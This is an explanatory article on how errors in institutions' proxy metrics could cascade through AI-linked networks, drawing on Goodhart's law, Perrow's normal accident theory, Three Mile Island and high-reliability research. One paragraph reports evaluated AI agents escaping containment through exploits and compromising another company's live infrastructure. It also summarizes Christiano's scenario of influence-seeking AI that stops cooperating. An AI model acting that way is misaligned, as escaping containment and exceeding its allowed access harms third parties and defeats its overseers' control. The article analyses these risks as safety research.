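# Cascading metric failures: complexity, tight coupling and slack in networks of AI-optimized institutions

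## How accidents arise in complex, tightly coupled systems

A cascading metric failure occurs when an error in one institution's measure of success changes what other institutions do and so causes errors or losses there. Hospitals, banks and government agencies all use such measures to guide decisions, and artificial intelligence (AI) lets them optimize the measures harder and act on them faster. Whether an error spreads or dies out depends a good deal on how much spare time and capacity there is between institutions. Two older ideas help explain these failures. Goodhart's law, from monetary economics, concerns what happens to a measure when people use it as a target. Normal accident theory is the work of the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and asked how small failures combine into large ones.

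### What a target does to a measure

A minister can measure how long emergency patients wait at every hospital in England but can't see how well each hospital treats them. In the early 2000s the British government required hospitals to deal with a rising share of emergency patients within four hours, and it combined the results on this and dozens of other targets into a published star rating. Managers whose hospitals scored badly risked dismissal. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) describe the general scheme, in which a central authority sets measurable targets, monitors performance against them, and ties rewards or penalties to the results. They consider this kind of indirect control necessary for governing any complex system.

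The waiting time is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that an institution uses to guide its decisions in place of the outcome it wants, here prompt and good care. Its proxy error is the gap between the metric and that outcome.

By the official count, the four-hour target for emergency departments worked. The share of patients who spent more than four hours there fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004, and patients were more satisfied. But in 2004-05, when the official share within four hours was 96 per cent, only 77 per cent of surveyed patients recalled a stay that short. Patients' memories of waiting times are unreliable, so the 19-point gap is only a rough sign of proxy error. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations for the period in which the government took its measurements. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until they were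 confident of meeting the target. An ambulance with a patient on board cannot answer the next call, and Bevan and Hood think the practice may have delayed help to seriously ill people; they point to one death. Although nobody counted the delays, this is a small example of a cascading metric failure, because the hospitals improved their figures by leaving the ambulance service with fewer ambulances for other calls.

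England still has the four-hour target. According to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026), hospitals met it for 74.9 per cent of visits in 2025-26, up from 70.8 per cent in 2022-23. About 10 per cent of patients in the major and single-specialty departments waited twelve hours or more, against about 3 per cent before COVID-19. The two comparisons start from different years, and the auditors do not attribute either change to gaming. But the target does not capture how far a wait exceeds four hours, since a patient who leaves after five hours counts the same as one who leaves after twenty.

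Goodhart's law is the general form of the problem. Charles Goodhart, an economist writing about British monetary policy, warned that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once officials use it "for control purposes". People change their behavior when they know a number is being used to control them. But a metric can fail even when nobody cheats. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the proxy metric as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ the discrepancy, and model optimization as keeping only the cases in which M exceeds a high bar m. A case can clear the bar because G is large or because ξ is, so a higher bar selects for both. Suppose G and ξ are independent and follow bell curves with variances a and b. Among the cases that clear a very high bar, the average goal is then about m × a/(a + b), and the average discrepancy is about m × b/(a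 + b). With a = 3 and b = 1, about a quarter of a very high score is error on average, and that error grows as the bar rises.

Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign because the goal keeps rising too. The outcome is worse when the discrepancy is heavy-tailed (extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve) and the goal is not. Hard optimization then selects mostly for discrepancy, and progress on the goal stalls. In one example, where large discrepancies go with small values of the goal, optimization drives the goal towards its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes the same point about training AI models, where over-optimizing the proxy increasingly selects models with a large discrepancy. Harder optimization therefore widens proxy error in all of these cases but does outright damage in only some. Which case applies to a given hospital or bank depends on the tails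 of its goal and discrepancy, which hardly anyone has measured.

### Complexity and coupling

Goodhart's law concerns a single measure. Perrow explained how trouble spreads from one part of a system to another in his 1984 book, *Normal Accidents*, and condensed the argument in an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal* (2001). He starts from the premise that nothing people design, build and run is perfect. Equipment, procedures, operators and supplies can all fail, so people add alarms and other safeguards. Occasionally two or more failures, perhaps quite small ones, interact in a way that no designer anticipated and together get past the safeguards. How likely that is, and how far the damage goes, depends on how complex and how tightly coupled the system is.

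Interactive complexity is the degree to which a system's parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that are hard to see. In a complex system, parts sit close together and subsystems interconnect. Components share connections, so one failure can disable several of them at once (a common-mode failure). Feedback loops run between the parts, controls interact, and few substitutes are available. Operators learn about the system's state indirectly, from instruments, and have a limited understanding of it. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex in this sense. The opposite is a linear system, in which parts stand apart, each control has a single purpose, and people can see directly what is going on. On an assembly line, for example, a breakdown in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

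Two parts of a system are tightly coupled when the link between them has little delay, slack or substitution, so that a change in one soon forces a change in the other. A loosely coupled system lets people pause, reorder the steps or try another method, but a tightly coupled one does not. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a short summary from a US health research agency, offers a rougher test, under which a system is complex when no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action, and tightly coupled when a process must finish within a certain time once it has started.

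The two properties vary independently, so Perrow draws them as a chart with four cells.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, trade schools, the post office | Universities, welfare agencies |

If a dam gives way, engineers can say which part failed and why, but they cannot stop the damage from spreading downstream. A university has many unexpected interactions, and even values them, but it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. Only the systems in the top right-hand cell, which are both complex and tightly coupled, produce surprises and leave no time to work them out.

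A system's place on the chart reflects how its owners currently run it, so it can change if they run it differently. Perrow observes that most systems become more linear over time, as when the jet engine replaced the more complex piston engine. Coupling in air traffic control loosened somewhat once separation rules and narrow routes became technically feasible.

The chart also separates two kinds of accident. In a component failure accident, a part fails and the consequences follow a foreseeable path, even if nobody can stop them. In a system accident, which Perrow also calls a normal accident, several failures interact in a way that nobody foresaw. Component failure accidents are far more common, and they are preventable. They include most of the famous disasters. Perrow puts Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez* in this class because designers, managers and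 workers made large, avoidable mistakes in each of them. A pure system accident can happen without serious wrongdoing or pressure to produce, though such pressure makes one more likely by increasing the number of small failures that can interact.

### Three Mile Island

The theory grew out of the accident at Three Mile Island. Perrow had written a paper for the presidential commission that investigated it, and he used the phrase "normal accident" in *Normal accident at Three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981), three years before the book.

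Water in a reactor's primary circuit carries heat from the core to steam generators, where a separate supply of feedwater removes it. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the main feedwater pumps stopped at Three Mile Island's second reactor. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown. Backup pumps started, but closed valves blocked their pipes. Pressure rose in the primary circuit and a relief valve opened to release it, also as designed. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water began to escape as steam. The fourth failure was in the control room, where an indicator light led the operators to believe the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent.

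Perrow notes that three of these four failures had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could have handled any one of them easily, but together they produced indications that he describes as "correct, but misleading". The light correctly showed that the signal had been sent, but the valve was stuck open. The water level reading was also misleading. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, no instrument measured the water over the core, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. Staff inferred the level from the pressurizer, a tank that regulates pressure. With the valve stuck open, the pressurizer was filling while the core lost water. Operators had learned never to let that tank fill completely, so they cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less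 than 100. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and operators had no way to tell which were important. The leak ran for over two hours, and more than half of the core melted. Very little radiation escaped, and the NRC reports no detectable effects on health.

Both readings were proxy metrics. Operators used the light to judge whether the valve was closed and the tank level to judge whether the core had enough water, and under ordinary conditions both were good enough. Nobody had gamed them, but the plant had entered a state in which they no longer matched the conditions they were meant to indicate. The operators relied on the tank level and turned a leak into a meltdown. The President's Commission concluded that full emergency cooling would have prevented the core damage even with the valve open.

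It is debatable how well the accident at Three Mile Island fits Perrow's theory. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant with a reactor from the same supplier, and the operators there had also interfered with the emergency cooling. An engineer at the supplier warned in a memorandum, 13 months before Three Mile Island, that the same error in other circumstances could cause a very serious accident, but no new instructions reached the operators. The President's Commission judged such an accident "eventually inevitable" and declined to treat operator error as the fundamental cause, but it blamed poor training, confusing procedures, a bad control room and a failure to pass on lessons. It thought a few inexpensive changes to the control room would have helped significantly. Perrow argues that the structure of the plant made an accident inevitable eventually, however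 hard everyone tried. The memorandum counts against his view, since at least one person had foreseen the dangerous combination. The commission's view implies that better training and control panels could solve the problem, whereas Perrow thinks such a plant needs a simpler, more loosely coupled design and that some systems are dangerous enough that society should give them up.

A system accident is "normal" in the sense that it is an inescapable result of how the system's parts connect, not in the sense that it is frequent. It is rare because many conditions have to occur together, and a catastrophe is rarer still. After Bhopal, the US government calculated that American plants had had 17 releases with the same catastrophic potential in 20 years. In none of them were the other conditions for a catastrophe, such as the wind and an unwarned population nearby, all present. A long run without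 disaster is therefore weak evidence that a system of this type is safe.

### Slack, buffers and redundancy

Slack is time, stock, staff, money or capacity beyond what normal operation requires. A buffer is slack placed between two parts so that a problem in one does not immediately reach the other, such as a stock of half-finished goods between two machines. Redundancy is a second means of doing or checking the same thing, such as a backup pump or a second gauge.

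Spare hospital beds are a form of slack. English hospitals filled an average of 92 per cent of their general beds in 2025-26, above the 85 per cent that the Royal College of Emergency Medicine advises. When the wards are full, patients who need a bed stay in the emergency department and others queue behind them. The location of slack matters as much as the amount. The number of hospital doctors rose by 34 per cent between March 2021 and March 2025, but waiting times did not improve in proportion. The National Audit Office suggests that full beds and delayed discharges may be among the reasons.

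Loosely coupled systems tend to have buffers and substitutes by luck, or "fortuitously", as Perrow puts it. The university, for example, can find a substitute dean without having planned for one. In a tightly coupled system, people must design these protections in beforehand, so they mostly guard against failures that someone thought of. Luck can still help in such a system. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at 9 per cent of its power when its valve stuck, and the operators had about 20 minutes to shut off the leak without serious consequences. The engineer judged in the memorandum that at full power the same event would quite possibly have uncovered the core.

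### Where AI-run institutions would fall

Most organizations managed by targets are in the loosely coupled half of Perrow's chart, including ordinary agencies and most manufacturing. But he lists banks and hospitals as both complex and tightly coupled. According to AHRQ PSNet, hospitals are the only part of health care that meets both conditions.

Perrow also holds that a whole field of organizations can have a system accident. His example comes from the sociologist Lee Clarke, who studied the dioxin contamination of a government building in Binghamton, New York. A simple component failure caused the contamination, but the organizations involved then fought over the cause, the responsibility and the cleanup, and their entanglement led to a cascade of failures to deal with it. Another of Perrow's cases is more closely related to metrics. A large reinsurance company found that it earned more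 by moving premiums between currencies than by careful underwriting, so it cut its property inspectors and encouraged those who remained to sign up riskier properties to increase volume. More fires and explosions followed. The link between currency profits and plant safety was complex, and few plant managers would have watched for it, but nothing in the story suggests that it was fast.

AI could tighten such links. Software that acts on a metric within seconds removes the delay in which somebody might have noticed an error, and institutions that rely on the same model acquire a common-mode connection. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) lists "strong coupling" among its risks because AI agents that trust and rely on one another may amplify errors, even when the other agents' actions do harm. How many real institutions have such links is a separate question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*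 (2026) cautions that applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment requires an account of the relevant interactions, and Perrow himself came to doubt that the world was as tightly coupled as he had thought. Whether linked institutions run by AI on metrics belong in the complex and tightly coupled cell depends on how fast each link carries an error and what could stop or slow it.

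## The case that linked institutions run on metrics will fail together

People who expect these networks to fail start from two places. Some apply Perrow's accident theory to AI, and others ask what Goodhart's law implies when a whole economy optimizes proxy metrics. Their reasoning fits into one argument:

1. Every institution acts on proxy metrics, and every proxy metric has some error.
2. One institution's output is another's input, so an error can pass between them.
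3. Automation adds links between institutions and removes delay from the links that already exist.
4. Competition removes slack, because spare staff, stock and time cost money.
5. New checks do not appear fast enough to replace the lost delay and slack.
6. So errors that institutions once absorbed will spread.

The argument needs the premise about new checks, because a network could lose most of its slack without its members failing together if they got better at catching errors.

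Suppose a hospital bases its decisions on its number of free beds, and its software counts a bed as free once it predicts that the patient will leave that day. Some of those patients stay, so the count is too high. If an ambulance dispatcher phones the ward before sending anyone, a nurse corrects the figure and the error goes no further. But if dispatch software reads the count directly, the ambulances set off at once. A second hospital, whose software predicts a quiet evening, may send nurses home just before the ambulances turn round and head there. Nobody has cheated, and every program has worked as designed. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies safety engineering to AI, notes that accidents can occur even when every component meets its specification.

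Some errors also become harder to see as people act on them. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of algorithms that predict house prices. The predictions influence what people pay, and those prices feed into the next predictions. A forecast that started out wrong can look right because buyers believed it.

### Coupling has tightened since 2018

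Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, argued that AI systems already met both of Perrow's conditions. They were complex because nobody could directly see how a trained network reached its output, and a wrong output might come from a sensor, the training data or an attack. They were tightly coupled because software used in trading, cyberspace and war could act too quickly for a supervisor to stop it. Maas warned that requiring a person to approve each action might not help, because operators may authorize even a wrong request out of habit, and cited a 2003 case in which faulty identification equipment led Patriot air-defense units to shoot down friendly aircraft. Maas argued that regulators had to treat normal accidents "not as a possibility, but as an inevitability".

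Maas allowed for two exceptions. Slow human organizations that carry out an algorithm's decisions, as in criminal sentencing, have time to spot mistakes. In fields such as health care and transport, everyone wants the system to be safe, so rivals may share what they learn from failures. Competition weakens both protections, most of all in war, where each side gains from acting first and doesn't want to help the other avoid accidents.

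Five years later, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, instead put the AI of their day in the complex but loosely coupled cell of Perrow's chart, along with universities, because "few systems pipe models together". That was debatable even then, since the same essay describes many language applications as chains of models. Bianchi and colleagues expected algorithms to start interacting directly, which would move AI into the complex, tightly coupled cell with nuclear plants, and they thought an accident would then be a matter of time.

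Another part of the case is that ordinary engineering progress can remove a buffer. Early machine translation had several separate steps, and engineers ran a sanity check on each. In newer systems a single network does the whole job, so engineers can't catch errors between steps. A faster model with the same error rate also makes more errors per hour.

Developers now routinely build AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, that pass work to one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a literature review in which a lead agent divides the question among subagents. An error by one agent can then reach the others, though more reliable agents start fewer of these cascades. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organizational boundaries, explains that errors spread when one agent accepts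 another's wrong output as valid. This is more likely if the agents run on the same model, because they share its blind spots, or if they lose track of the overall objective, because then none of them checks the result against it.

These accounts mostly concern agents working on a common task. Separate institutions might check each other's figures more carefully, since they have different interests, or less carefully, since nobody is responsible for the whole network.

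People still have a place in these arrangements, but as more agents interact, more of the human work consists of coordinating them and verifying what they produce, according to *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). A heavy load of checking encourages people to take shortcuts, and long reliance on AI erodes their abilities. If that is right, the remaining human check gets worse as more comes to depend on it.

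At least one automated failure has crossed from one company to another. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment through a series of exploits and compromised live infrastructure at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's own report on the incident. The case supports the premise that failures can spread between linked institutions, although this failure was an intrusion rather than a misleading metric. Evidence that agents fail together in deployed systems was still limited when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February. Much of the other support for the premise is expert opinion. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, feared that agents would exploit vulnerabilities "faster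 than humans can intervene".

### Sudden collapse

Pessimists often conflate two predictions. In a sudden collapse, an error spreads through many institutions before anyone can stop it, and the damage is obvious. In a slow loss of correction, people lose the ability to notice and repair proxy errors, even if nothing breaks on any particular day. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a version of each in a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*.

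Christiano's sudden version begins with a shock such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The shock puts a few automated systems in conditions unlike those of their training, and they fail. Their failures enlarge the disturbance, which pushes more systems outside familiar conditions, and frightened people make matters worse. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure and doubts that unaided humans could withstand it without a large and expensive effort to depend less on machines. There might be little warning, because a society that is good at fixing small failures may never see a medium-sized one, and so may not learn how large the danger is. Maas similarly worries that people may not recognize a near-accident in an opaque system.

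Unlike the numbered argument, Christiano's scenario assumes that training has produced AI systems that seek influence and that stop cooperating once society can no longer recover from their failure. Christiano regards this as the key difference from a normal accident, because the systems would still be there afterwards and people probably could not get rid of them. Institutions that merely follow faulty metrics could also collapse together, but they would have a better chance of rebuilding.

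Kolt and colleagues draw on complexity theory, the study of systems with many interacting parts, to explain the risk of sudden collapse. Damage to a few points in one network can spread to another and back again. For example, a power cut can take down internet service, and that outage can cause further power cuts. They imagine a similar loop in which AI controls the water supply that cools the data centers AI runs on. They also point to foundation models, large models that many companies adapt for their own products, because a small defect in one can reach all of those products. They think AI systems with few outside connections probably pose less severe risks.

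The fastest scenario comes from Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Two countries each build an automated system to watch the other's weapons and program it to retaliate with full force if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In a second version, people monitor the system and make the decision themselves, but they have public instructions to retaliate, so a malfunction has the same result. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, they act on what their instruments show. A human decision therefore provides slack only if the person has time and some other way to find out what is happening. Critch adds that a slower war would give peacemakers more chances to step in.

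### Slow loss of correction

The other half of Christiano's essay imagines that machine learning makes people much better at getting "what we can measure". Reducing reported crimes, for instance, is easier to optimize than preventing crime, because anyone can count reports. For a while people notice when a proxy metric goes wrong, and they replace it or restrict how institutions may pursue it. As the system grows more complex, they need automated trial and error to make these corrections too, and that process also optimizes for something easy to measure. Police forces might end up hiding their own failures and suppressing complaints, which would improve their figures while removing the evidence the public would need to see that policing had got worse. Christiano doesn't expect a clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because many people really would be getting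 richer.

Critch explains why institutions might carry on regardless. In the "production web", a fictional scenario, companies adopt software that makes management decisions, and companies without it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, and their software pursues production. Goods become very cheap. Competition law does not stop this, because its test in Critch's story is consumer welfare, and consumers seem to be doing well. That test is also a proxy metric, and the companies satisfy it while using up the farmland and water that people need to survive.

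The story has several versions, to show that the outcome does not depend on which institutions take which steps. In one, human-run banks are too slow and the companies stop using them. In another, the banks automate and keep up. Some governments demand detailed reports, but the companies move to countries with looser rules, and those countries grow. Stricter countries then relax their rules or fall behind. Competitive pressure drives every version. Critch acknowledges that competition has sometimes raised safety standards, so the premise that competition removes slack cannot be true of every industry.

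Critch also argues that tight coupling tends to lead to more tight coupling, because people often fix the problems of one tight link by adding another. For example, once dispatch software acts immediately on a hospital's bed count, the hospital needs software that corrects the count immediately, and each program then depends on the other.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to the economy, culture and the state together. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the systems need their work. As AI replaces human labor and judgment, both kinds of influence weaken. Competition encourages this replacement, and because the systems depend on one another, losing influence over one can weaken people's position in the others. The loss can happen without any sudden event and may be impossible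 to reverse.

The historical evidence for slow loss is better than the evidence about AI. Barkett and colleagues apply the "normalization of deviance", a concept from research on the *Challenger* disaster, to AI developers. Before the 1986 launch, engineers knew that seals in the shuttle's booster rockets were eroding in flight. Each safe return seemed to confirm that the erosion was acceptable, and eventually engineers who objected to a launch had to prove that it was unsafe. NASA was in effect using the absence of disaster as a proxy metric for safety. Boeing employees carried out much of the safety work on the 737 MAX that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw, and two of the aircraft crashed. AI companies likewise define and conduct most of the tests that are supposed to restrain them.

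Barkett and colleagues chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, but acknowledge that the cases cannot show how often such drift ends in failure. The cases also give little support to normal accident theory, since Perrow did not count *Challenger* as a system accident.

### What each prediction requires

The two predictions share the premise that proxy metrics contain errors, but they use the rest of the argument differently.

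| Premise | Sudden collapse | Slow loss of correction |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy metrics contain errors | Essential, though one brief error may be enough | Essential, and the error must last or grow |
| One institution's output is another's input | Essential | Essential only for the loss to spread beyond one institution |
| Automation adds links and removes delay | Essential, at least for the loss of delay | Not essential; automation matters because it replaces people who would notice errors |
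| Competition removes slack | Essential | Not essential; competition matters because it punishes anyone who stops to fix a metric |
| New checks do not keep up | Must hold during the hours or days of a crisis | Must hold for years |

A network with plenty of slack could therefore still lose its ability to correct errors. Slack might even contribute to that loss, because a buffer that absorbs an error can also hide it. In the hospital example, a few spare beds would let the wrong count go unnoticed for months.

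Evidence for one prediction can count against the other. A crash is hard to ignore and gives people a reason to repair the metric that caused it, whereas slow loss continues more easily when there is no crash. But slow loss can also lead to a collapse. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has proposed a scenario in which AI-related harms accumulate, wear down a society's resilience and eventually cause its breakdown. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. The societies they describe move towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often resisted new technologies or changed their course. This objection challenges the premise about new checks, since organized opposition is one way a society corrects itself.

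Both predictions also need more detailed evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls for separate evidence that a failure starts, that it spreads, that the safeguards against it fail and that recovery becomes impossible. Evidence for one step does not establish the others. Its caution about applying Perrow to AI is also a call for detail. For the bed count, describing the relevant interactions would mean identifying the programs that read it, how soon they act on it and who could overrule them. For slow loss, showing that people have delegated decisions to AI is not enough, since they may still be able to reverse those decisions or replace the system.

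Most of the pessimists' examples don't meet this standard. Critch's companies are fictional, and Christiano doesn't name a real police force. Kolt and colleagues' clearest example of a cascade between networks, the power cuts and internet failures, doesn't require AI.

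## The case that such networks hold up, and the tests of accident theory

The year 2000 computer problem supports the opposing case. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so on 1 January 2000 a computer might act as if it were 1900. The flaw was in so many programs and embedded chips that some people expected failures to combine into disasters. Organizations repaired a great deal of software beforehand, and in *Accidents, Normal* Perrow credits them with apparently preventing a worldwide normal accident. Some systems still failed, including cash machines, credit card systems and numerous power plants. But the failures stayed isolated, and Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and many others had thought.

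Perrow suggested that his theory suits single systems with fixed connections between their parts, such as one nuclear plant or one aircraft. The links between those systems may be much looser. He contrasted the engineer's picture of these links, a grid, with the sociologist's, a web. In a grid, each part depends on particular connections, and a break in one can bring down the next. In a web, relationships overlap and duplicate one another, dissolve and form again, and offer many routes to the same goal. Most of these routes are unplanned, and operators and even customers discover them when the usual route fails. For example, a shopper pays cash when the card machine is down.

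A web would weaken the pessimists' second premise. One institution's output may still be another's input, but an institution that can get the same input elsewhere doesn't have to act on a bad one. A dispatcher who distrusts a hospital's bed count can phone the ward or ask an ambulance crew that has just been there.

The year 2000 was an easy test in some respects. Everyone knew the date and the cause, and Perrow thinks it helped that the whole world was watching for failures. Proxy errors come without such warning, and they are harder to spot than a dead cash machine because a wrong bed count looks just like a right one. Institutions probably also had fewer direct software links in 2000 than they have now. Perrow did not withdraw his advice to redesign or give up the most dangerous systems, since a nuclear plant is tightly coupled inside even if the world around it is not.

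### How aircraft carriers avoid accidents

High-reliability theory concerns what happens inside systems, whereas Perrow's web concerns the links between them. Its developers, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and later Karl Weick, asked how a few organizations do hazardous work every day with very few serious accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019) describes the aim as finding changes in organization and behavior that make accidents rarer and less severe, which is more modest than eliminating them.

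The best-known research is on flight operations aboard US Navy aircraft carriers. Crews launch and land jets on a short, moving runway, and fuel them with the engines running and live bombs nearby. Many of the sailors are about 20 years old, and almost the entire crew changes about every forty months. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how the crews cope.

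After a carrier leaves the shipyard, its crew builds up to full tempo gradually. They spend many weeks qualifying the deck to handle individual aircraft, and many more working with increasing numbers. Training never stops after that, and all but the most junior people teach others while they learn. Long-serving chief petty officers move between similar ships and take their knowledge with them. The written guidelines mainly list what not to do, based on past errors, and the crew learns the rest at sea. Rochlin and colleagues also find an advantage in the turnover, because newcomers keep questioning routines that a settled crew might stop thinking about.

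On a carrier's flight deck, even the lowest-ranked sailor has the authority and the duty to stop operations on seeing a danger. Nobody punishes sailors for a wrong call, and superiors often praise them publicly for a right one. Officers decide the next day's flights largely by arguing. Crews are also cautious about technology. Operators of sophisticated radars log data with grease pencils, and sailors manually set and check the indicators for the cables that stop landing aircraft. The Navy tends to change a working method only after a unit has demonstrated an improvement in the field.

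These habits address a problem for which Perrow saw no clear solution. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because events move fast and only the top of the organization sees the whole. A complex system needs decentralized control, because only the people close to the equipment can make sense of a strange combination of small failures. Perrow doubted that an organization could have both at once. The carrier switches between them. Its formal hierarchy is steep, but during flight operations its crew behave more like colleagues.

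Weick and his co-authors later reduced the theory to five hallmarks. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, a critique of both schools by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues, lists them. People in such organizations worry about small failures, distrust simple explanations, pay attention to the front line, prepare to recover from errors, and defer to experience. A hospital with these habits would take one nurse's complaint about the bed count as a sign that the count might be wrong on every ward, and it would let the nurse stop the ambulances.

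### Habits or slack?

In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that high reliability theory is wrong about why these organizations are safe. Air traffic control is safe, they argue, because its designers deliberately decoupled it. Controllers work in separate sectors, hand aircraft over in a limited number of controlled ways, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. The researchers who studied carriers did their fieldwork in peacetime, when officers can delay a landing or divert the aircraft. La Porte and Consolini also reported that these organizations had "nearly full knowledge" of the technical side of their work, which is hard to reconcile with interactive complexity. If Dulac and colleagues are right, carriers and air traffic control belong outside Perrow's dangerous cell, and his theory predicts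 their good record.

Rochlin and colleagues themselves observed a case that supports the same conclusion. To save money, the Navy cut one carrier's preparation by two weeks. The crew had the Navy's usual habits, but it had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher.

It is also unclear how good the safety record is. Roberts proposed calling an organization highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any hazardous organization meets this definition, because one can imagine a possible failure every second. They want to compare accident rates for a particular activity over a common period, and by that standard aircraft carrier landings are relatively dangerous.

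The habits may also be hard to transfer. A carrier in peacetime launches and lands aircraft mainly for practice, so safety rarely conflicts with anything else. Banks and hospitals have other goals, and their proxy metrics often measure those instead of safety. NASA's managers said that safety came first, but before the 2003 *Columbia* accident the agency gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to a space station deadline. Good habits can also vanish quickly. An article from APSF (2003), a US foundation for anesthesia safety, describes how the submarine USS *Greeneville* hit a Japanese fishing boat after two crew members failed to question their commanding officer, although their jobs required it. According to the article, the submarine's culture of reliability had collapsed within hours.

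Most of this research covers units much smaller than a network of institutions. *Organizing for Reliability* acknowledges that the original studies looked at parts of larger organizations, which may not represent the whole. The APSF article extends the idea to groups, and says that a naval battle group is reliable only if its ships share information openly and let the people who have that information decide. But unlike hospitals, insurers and banks, the ships in a battle group have a common commander.

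### Near misses with nuclear weapons

In a 1993 book, the political scientist Scott Sagan compared how well the two theories explained accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defense system, where one failure could have been catastrophic. Perrow reports that Sagan found high-reliability theory wanting. The organizations often failed to learn from accidents, or learned the wrong lessons, and their training was ineffective. Sagan attributes this partly to the limits on what people can think through under great uncertainty, and partly to each group's own interests, which tended to prevail over safety. He also argues that backups can do more harm than good. The point about interests applies to proxy metrics too, since a hospital manager who could lose a job over a bad star rating has little reason to publicize an error that makes the hospital look better.

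In a 1979 near miss, US missile warning computers falsely reported a major Soviet nuclear attack, and the United States began preparing to retaliate. According to *Machine Failing*, a 2024 study of military software accidents, the coincidences behind the alert included training data entering the system while a ground station circuit briefly failed.

Leveson and colleagues point out that Sagan's cases fit either theory. A near miss shows both that the world came close to disaster and that the defenses held, so counting near misses can't show which theory is right. It would help to know how many safeguards were still untouched each time, and whether the one that worked did so by design or by luck.

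### How many accidents does the theory explain?

In *The limits of normal accident theory*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues that Perrow's theory covers only a very small category of accidents, that its terms are too vague to settle which accidents belong in that category, and that it is wrong in some crucial respects. He thinks later additions about interest groups and power, such as Sagan's, replace the theory rather than expand it. He also finds the theory of very little use for policy.

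Perrow largely concedes that system accidents are rare, since he counts none of the famous disasters in the years after his book, from Bhopal to *Exxon Valdez*, as one. Avoidable mistakes can also be as deadly as the system accidents he feared. Bhopal alone killed at least 4,000 people, so severity is not a clear reason to give the rarer type of accident most of the attention.

Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, also argues that ordinary management failures explain Perrow's main example. Theories of management failure stress failures to pass on information, and the unheeded memorandum about Davis-Besse fits that account well. In a later article, *Issues in safety science*, Hopkins writes that normal accident theory "fails to explain any real accident", though he considers high-reliability theory problematic too. *Unsafe at any AUC* likewise holds that people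 knew beforehand about the hazards behind the famous disasters and did not act on them, for social, political and economic reasons.

Perrow's encyclopedia entry contains a partial answer. Investigators blame an accident on conditions A and B because both were present, but nobody investigates the plants that had A and B and no accident. Ignored memos may be just as common at plants that never melt down. If so, poor communication cannot be the whole explanation, and the way failures combine has to be part of it.

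Leveson and colleagues accept that complexity and tight coupling make a design riskier, but object that Perrow rates whole industries on both properties. If his chart were right, they argue, the industries it rates as both complex and tightly coupled should have the most accidents. Yet no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident and airliners were remarkably safe, while mining, which the chart rates low on coupling, has historically been very dangerous.

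A high accident total for mining does not contradict Perrow, because he expects system accidents to be rare everywhere and says that most mining accidents are component failures. But it is then hard to see what evidence would contradict him. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* notes that a record without normal accidents never rules out a future one. Perrow also admitted that he might have placed some systems on his chart partly according to how often they failed, which would make his argument circular.

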